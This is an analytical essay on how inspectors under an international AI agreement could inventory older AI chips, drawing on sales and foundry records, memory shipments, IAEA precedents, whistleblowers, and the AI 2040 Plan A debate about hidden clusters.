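A higher cluster threshold could again leave old machines out of the inventory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss exempting data centers that have few AI chips. They warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers. An exemption for sites with fewer than 5,000 chips would cover Huawei's 4,096-chip Cloud Brain II in Shenzhen and any TPU pod that had a site to itself.

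### Checking the first list

Even with a sound definition, inspectors have to verify each party's baseline declaration, which should give the model, serial number, location and condition of every chip. They need different methods to establish that the entries are correct and that the list is complete.

Random checks work well for testing whether the entries in an inventory are correct. If a state lists 10,000 chips and 500 of them are not where it says they are, a check of 60 random entries has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 500. But if the state leaves 500 chips off the list, inspectors could check every entry and never find them. To find unlisted chips, inspectors need records from someone other than the owner.

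Sales records are the natural starting point for an inventory, but the smuggling of Nvidia's chips shows how incomplete they can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, researchers found no public evidence for more than half of the smuggled capacity.

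Even an honest seller may record the wrong customer. Fortune (2026) reported that American prosecutors announced the arrest of a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026. They accuse him of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. If the charge is true, an inspector who relied on the sales records would have looked for those servers in the wrong country.

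Investigators can trace some restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 430 H100s at 2025 prices. C4ADS also found Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips within much larger contracts. These findings are useful evidence, but they account for a tiny part of Epoch AI's estimate.

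Smugglers have had less reason to move old AMD, Intel or Huawei chips, so the original sales records for those may be more accurate. But the records are old, and the first buyer named in one from 2019 may since have sold the chips, closed down or thrown away the paperwork.

Scrapped chips are even harder to account for. A chip that a recycler shredded in 2023 looks the same in the accounts as one that its owner moved to another building, because both have left the asset register. The recycler's invoice may give only a weight in kilograms. Inspectors can supervise destruction after an agreement begins, but for earlier years they can only judge whether an owner's claim to have scrapped chips is plausible. If one owner reports scrapping 40% of its MI250X cards and LUMI's operators have lost 5% of theirs, the owner should have to explain the difference.

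### How nuclear inspectors checked for completeness

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced this problem with uranium and plutonium. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the agency, which checks the declaration. Two cases from the early 1990s had very different outcomes.

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors reviewed years of operating records from its uranium enrichment plant, calculated how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have made, and compared the result with the declared stock. In 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining. The IAEA concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with the plant's records and found no sign that anything was missing. It probably could not have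 reached that conclusion if the government had not opened its sites and let its staff talk.

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The IAEA's chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times over three years. When the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA knew the declaration was wrong but could not establish how much plutonium was missing.

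Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers. However, they leave no chemical traces behind for a laboratory to date. An inventory check would have to look more like the one in South Africa, with production records as the starting point:

working dies made = chips in use + chips in storage + chips scrapped + chips unaccounted for

Suppose TSMC's records showed that it had made exactly 500 wafers of the first Ascend 910 for Huawei. At 120 dies per wafer, that is 60,000 dies. If 60% of them worked, Huawei got 36,000 chips. But if inspectors knew only that the working share was between 55% and 65%, the total could be from 33,000 to 39,000.

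An error of 3,000 chips matters under a strict limit, because at the best speed measured while training CodeGeeX, that many first-generation Ascends would do 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. If TSMC or Huawei's packaging contractors still have test results for individual dies, those would narrow the range a lot. Without them, inspectors could get the wafer count right, find no false entry in China's declaration and still be unable to rule out a useful hidden cluster.

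### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should mainly track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Their reasons are that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, that a covert data center may be hard to detect, that chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate, and that only a few companies make them. Inspectors would locate the chips once and then monitor them, for instance with security cameras.

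Monitoring chip factories now comes too late for old chips, since an inspector at a TSMC factory today learns nothing about a TPU v3 that left it in 2018. For existing chips, Scher and Thiergart propose combining self-reporting with physical inspections, in which inspectors visit data centers and count the chips. They also discuss verifying a chip's location by how quickly it responds to servers around the world. That requires new chips or an extra processor next to an existing one, which inspectors could add only after finding the chip.

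So could inspectors find the buildings after all? Old chips are at least less efficient. Excluding cooling and host servers, capacity worth 1,000 H100e at 16 bits would draw:

- 0.7 megawatts with H100s at full power
- up to 1.2 megawatts with first-generation Ascend 910s
- about 1.8 megawatts with TPU v3s

A TPU v3 cluster needs two and a half times the power, which makes it somewhat easier to notice. But a few megawatts is normal for a factory or cold store, and an electricity company could not tell from the bill what the customer was doing. Power records are more useful for checking a building that inspectors already suspect.

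Satellite images have the same limitation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that nobody had published a baseline assessment of what such images can reveal about data centers. Its two case studies, a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus, are both very large. The four Frontier cabinets that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven weeks would fit in one room of an existing building, so satellite images would show no construction.

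### Six layers of checks, three of them useful here

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split verification into two main jobs. One is to confirm that declared computing was used as claimed. The other is to confirm that there is no undeclared use, which includes ruling out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips. They propose six largely independent layers of checks:

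- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own if states implement it fully, so a violator would have to defeat all six. The scheme works poorly against hidden old chips. They predate any security features designed for treaty verification, and Baker and colleagues say that insecure chips may need replacing. Inspectors could attach taps and sensors to older hardware, but only where they know it exists, so finding hidden chips would fall to the three layers that depend on people.

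Those three could start almost at once because they need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their effectiveness is uncertain. Whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews on whether they can lie convincingly. Intelligence can come from spies, intercepted messages or hacked computers, but a state may be unable to show its evidence to third parties without exposing its sources and methods.

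A hidden cluster is much more likely to be exposed if many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per year of telling inspectors, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance that at least one tells within a year is about 39%. With 500, it is over 99%. The 1% is invented, and a government would pick people it trusted, so the real chances could be much lower. Still, the calculation suggests that whistleblowers would be much less likely to expose a small cluster in a military building than a forbidden run on most of Frontier, which would take computing time from hundreds of research projects.

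Whistleblowing and interviews seem to be a single layer of detection for a new project with handpicked people, because a small, loyal staff defeats both. This is less true of chips that have been in use for years. Procurement officers, technicians, former users and recycling firms knew about them before anyone had a reason to keep quiet, and some of those people have since changed jobs or moved abroad. Inspectors would do well to interview them early.

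Baker and colleagues also point to a rule from nuclear non-proliferation that lets inspectors treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. If a state refused to let inspectors into a warehouse that a former employee had named, other parties could respond before the inspectors had proved what was inside.

### Gathering chips early

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would have states not only find and count existing chips but also move them into monitored facilities and give inspectors continuing physical access. Intelligence agencies and domestic police would share the search, using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to undeclared sites.

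Delay makes every part of this harder. Scher and colleagues expect hardware to spread and the bottlenecks in chip production to loosen. Old chips also become harder to trace as records disappear and machines are dismantled. An inspector who visited LUMI today would find 11,912 cards in one building, but after it closes might find only invoices.

Owners would object to the cost and the loss of secrecy. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would burden industry and risk leaking sensitive information, but they think the alternative, a race toward superintelligence, would be much worse. They also hope that tamper-resistant controls on chips will later allow fewer inspections.

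Replacing old chips should cost less than replacing new ones. A government could offer to replace a laboratory's MI100s with a much smaller number of modern chips in a monitored building, then destroy the MI100s in front of inspectors. This would be harder to arrange with Google, which would have to replace thousands of chips that it says are fully booked. Replacement would not stop an owner who had decided to lie, but it would remove most of the innocent reasons for having unlisted chips, so inspectors could treat any they found later as suspicious.

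### Would anyone find 100,000 hidden chips?

The most recent argument about hidden chips concerns *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo leads. *AI 2040* presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI development and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040.

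Plan A depends on locating nearly all existing chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) writes that most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and that customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and other companies could lead inspectors to the rest. He reports the project's estimate that 98.5% would be found. Alexander contributed some writing to the plan but is not one of its authors, and the opinions he gives are his own. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast interview about the plan, similarly put about 99% of AI computing power in large data centers that states could declare.

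The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan well.

Percentages like these give little assurance about old chips, because new Nvidia chips and TPUs make up almost all of the computing power they measure. Even 1.5% of Epoch AI's 20 million H100e is 300,000 H100e. Known and estimated stocks of old TPUs, MI250Xs, Gaudi 2s and first-generation Ascends total about 70,000 H100e, using the top of each estimated range but counting only the documented TPU pods. Inspectors could therefore find 98.5% of the world's computing power and miss all of these chips.

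Kokotajlo's team argues that a covert project using the missing fraction would fall further behind under Plan A, because monitored projects keep growing. Alexander reports the team's calculation that a state using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This argument works for a loose agreement like Plan A but not for a strict cap such as the MIRI draft's, because monitored projects would not be growing.

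The same distinction came up in an online discussion of the plan, where one reader proposed that states should instead destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. Someone from the project's side replied that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little under Plan A but might gain a lot in a world without new chips, because it could spend years making its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while everyone else made no progress.

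The reader was less worried, thinking that states that had destroyed their own chip factories would be too afraid of AI to cheat. Spies would also have a better than 70% chance of discovering the project, and other countries would then bomb it. Most GPUs also break after about five years of use, and the cheater could not buy replacements.

Another participant disputed the first of these points, arguing that each country gains an advantage from having a slightly stronger AI than its rival, however dangerous both think AI is. Fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. Neither offered evidence, and the history of arms control includes both compliance and cheating.

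The 70% is a guess, and it applies to a world in which intelligence agencies are already on high alert. It also applies to a much larger project than old chips could support. To match 100,000 H100s on paper, a state would need about 385,000 first-generation Ascends, more than ten times the upper estimate for large sites, or about 290,000 910Bs, nearly half of all those made in 2024 and 2025. Customers would notice a 910B shortage that large.

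The point about wear applies more strongly to old chips, many of which are already more than five years old, but it does not justify leaving them off the inventory. A chip that has sat in a box since 2020 has not had five years of use, and a project that needs only four months to exceed a limit does not need durable hardware. Small stocks of old chips are less dangerous than the 100,000 GPUs in the debate, but they are more likely to escape a search because they involve fewer people, less power and smaller gaps in the records.

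### Chips made abroad

TSMC made every older chip in the first table above except the 910B, whose dies came partly from TSMC and partly from SMIC. Neither the United States nor China could change TSMC's records by giving an order at home. Washington could tell Google, AMD or Intel not to disclose chips, but inspectors could still compare the companies' declarations with wafer counts from Taiwan. Inspectors could do the same for Huawei's first Ascend 910s, whose production stopped in 2020.

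Inspectors should search these records by chip design as well as by customer, or they would miss orders like the one for Huawei's dies under Sophgo's name. A foundry needs a separate set of masks (the stencils that print a design onto silicon) for each chip design, and comparing masks makes it easy to spot two customers ordering the same die.

China might object that TSMC could misreport its figures to help the United States, because Taiwan depends on American protection. Inspectors could check those figures against shipments of high-bandwidth memory. Each MI250X or Gaudi 2 needs a fixed amount, and the companies that make it, mainly in South Korea, know how much they shipped and to whom. If TSMC understated the number of dies, memory shipments would exceed what the reported dies needed.

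TSMC's records show how many dies it shipped and the memory makers' records show how many stacks they sold, but neither set shows which building a chip is in today. The chip seller's records fill some of that gap. For example, Intel should know who first bought the Gaudi 2s it sold in China in 2023, though those buyers may have passed them on.

### Chips made at home

When chips are made domestically, inspectors lose their most valuable outside source on production, a foreign manufacturer. SMIC is in China, and Beijing could order it to withhold or alter its records. Even small errors would matter, because 1% of SMIC's advanced wafers from one month could yield 7,200 good 910B dies, or about 2,300 H100e. Foreign companies that sold SMIC its machines can help estimate its total capacity, but not how many wafers became AI chips rather than phone processors.

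Plan A would put auditors in the chip factories, which should work for future production. For chips that SMIC has already made, the best evidence available to other countries is the supply of memory. Estimates put China's foreign supply at 13 million stacks. The Ascends that SemiAnalysis counted for 2024 and forecast for 2025 would contain about 8 million of these, or use up 10.7 million if a quarter of packages failed. That leaves 2.3 million to 5 million stacks. Some are in other companies' chips, and Huawei is probably keeping many for the 910Cs it plans to build in 2026. But the leftover stacks could also supply at least 575,000 more 910Bs, which use four each.

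Inspectors could shrink that range by counting the memory that Huawei still has in storage, along with its bare dies.

Inspectors could also check a declared inventory against public documents that predate the agreement, such as Cambricon's published accounts, Hunan's provincial computing plan, and Chinese universities' procurement notices. C4ADS has already used the university notices to trace Nvidia chips. The people who wrote these documents had no treaty in mind, so they had less reason to falsify them for inspectors, although city governments tend to exaggerate their computing power. Researchers should save copies now, since a government preparing a false declaration could take the originals offline.

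Staff would be the most important source of information about these chips. Thousands of people at Huawei, SMIC, packaging companies and city computing centers know something about them, but few live outside China, and an informer in China would take a much greater risk than an engineer at Google or Intel. An agreement could require each government to allow private interviews and let witnesses move abroad with their families. If Beijing refused, other parties would have to rely on intelligence and the memory records.

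The memory records will also become less useful as CXMT makes more high-bandwidth memory in China. Huawei has said that its new 950PR would use lower-cost memory of its own design. Inspectors trying to work out how many 910Bs exist have foreign records for the years up to 2025, but for a chip with a SMIC die and Chinese memory, nearly all the production records will be in China.
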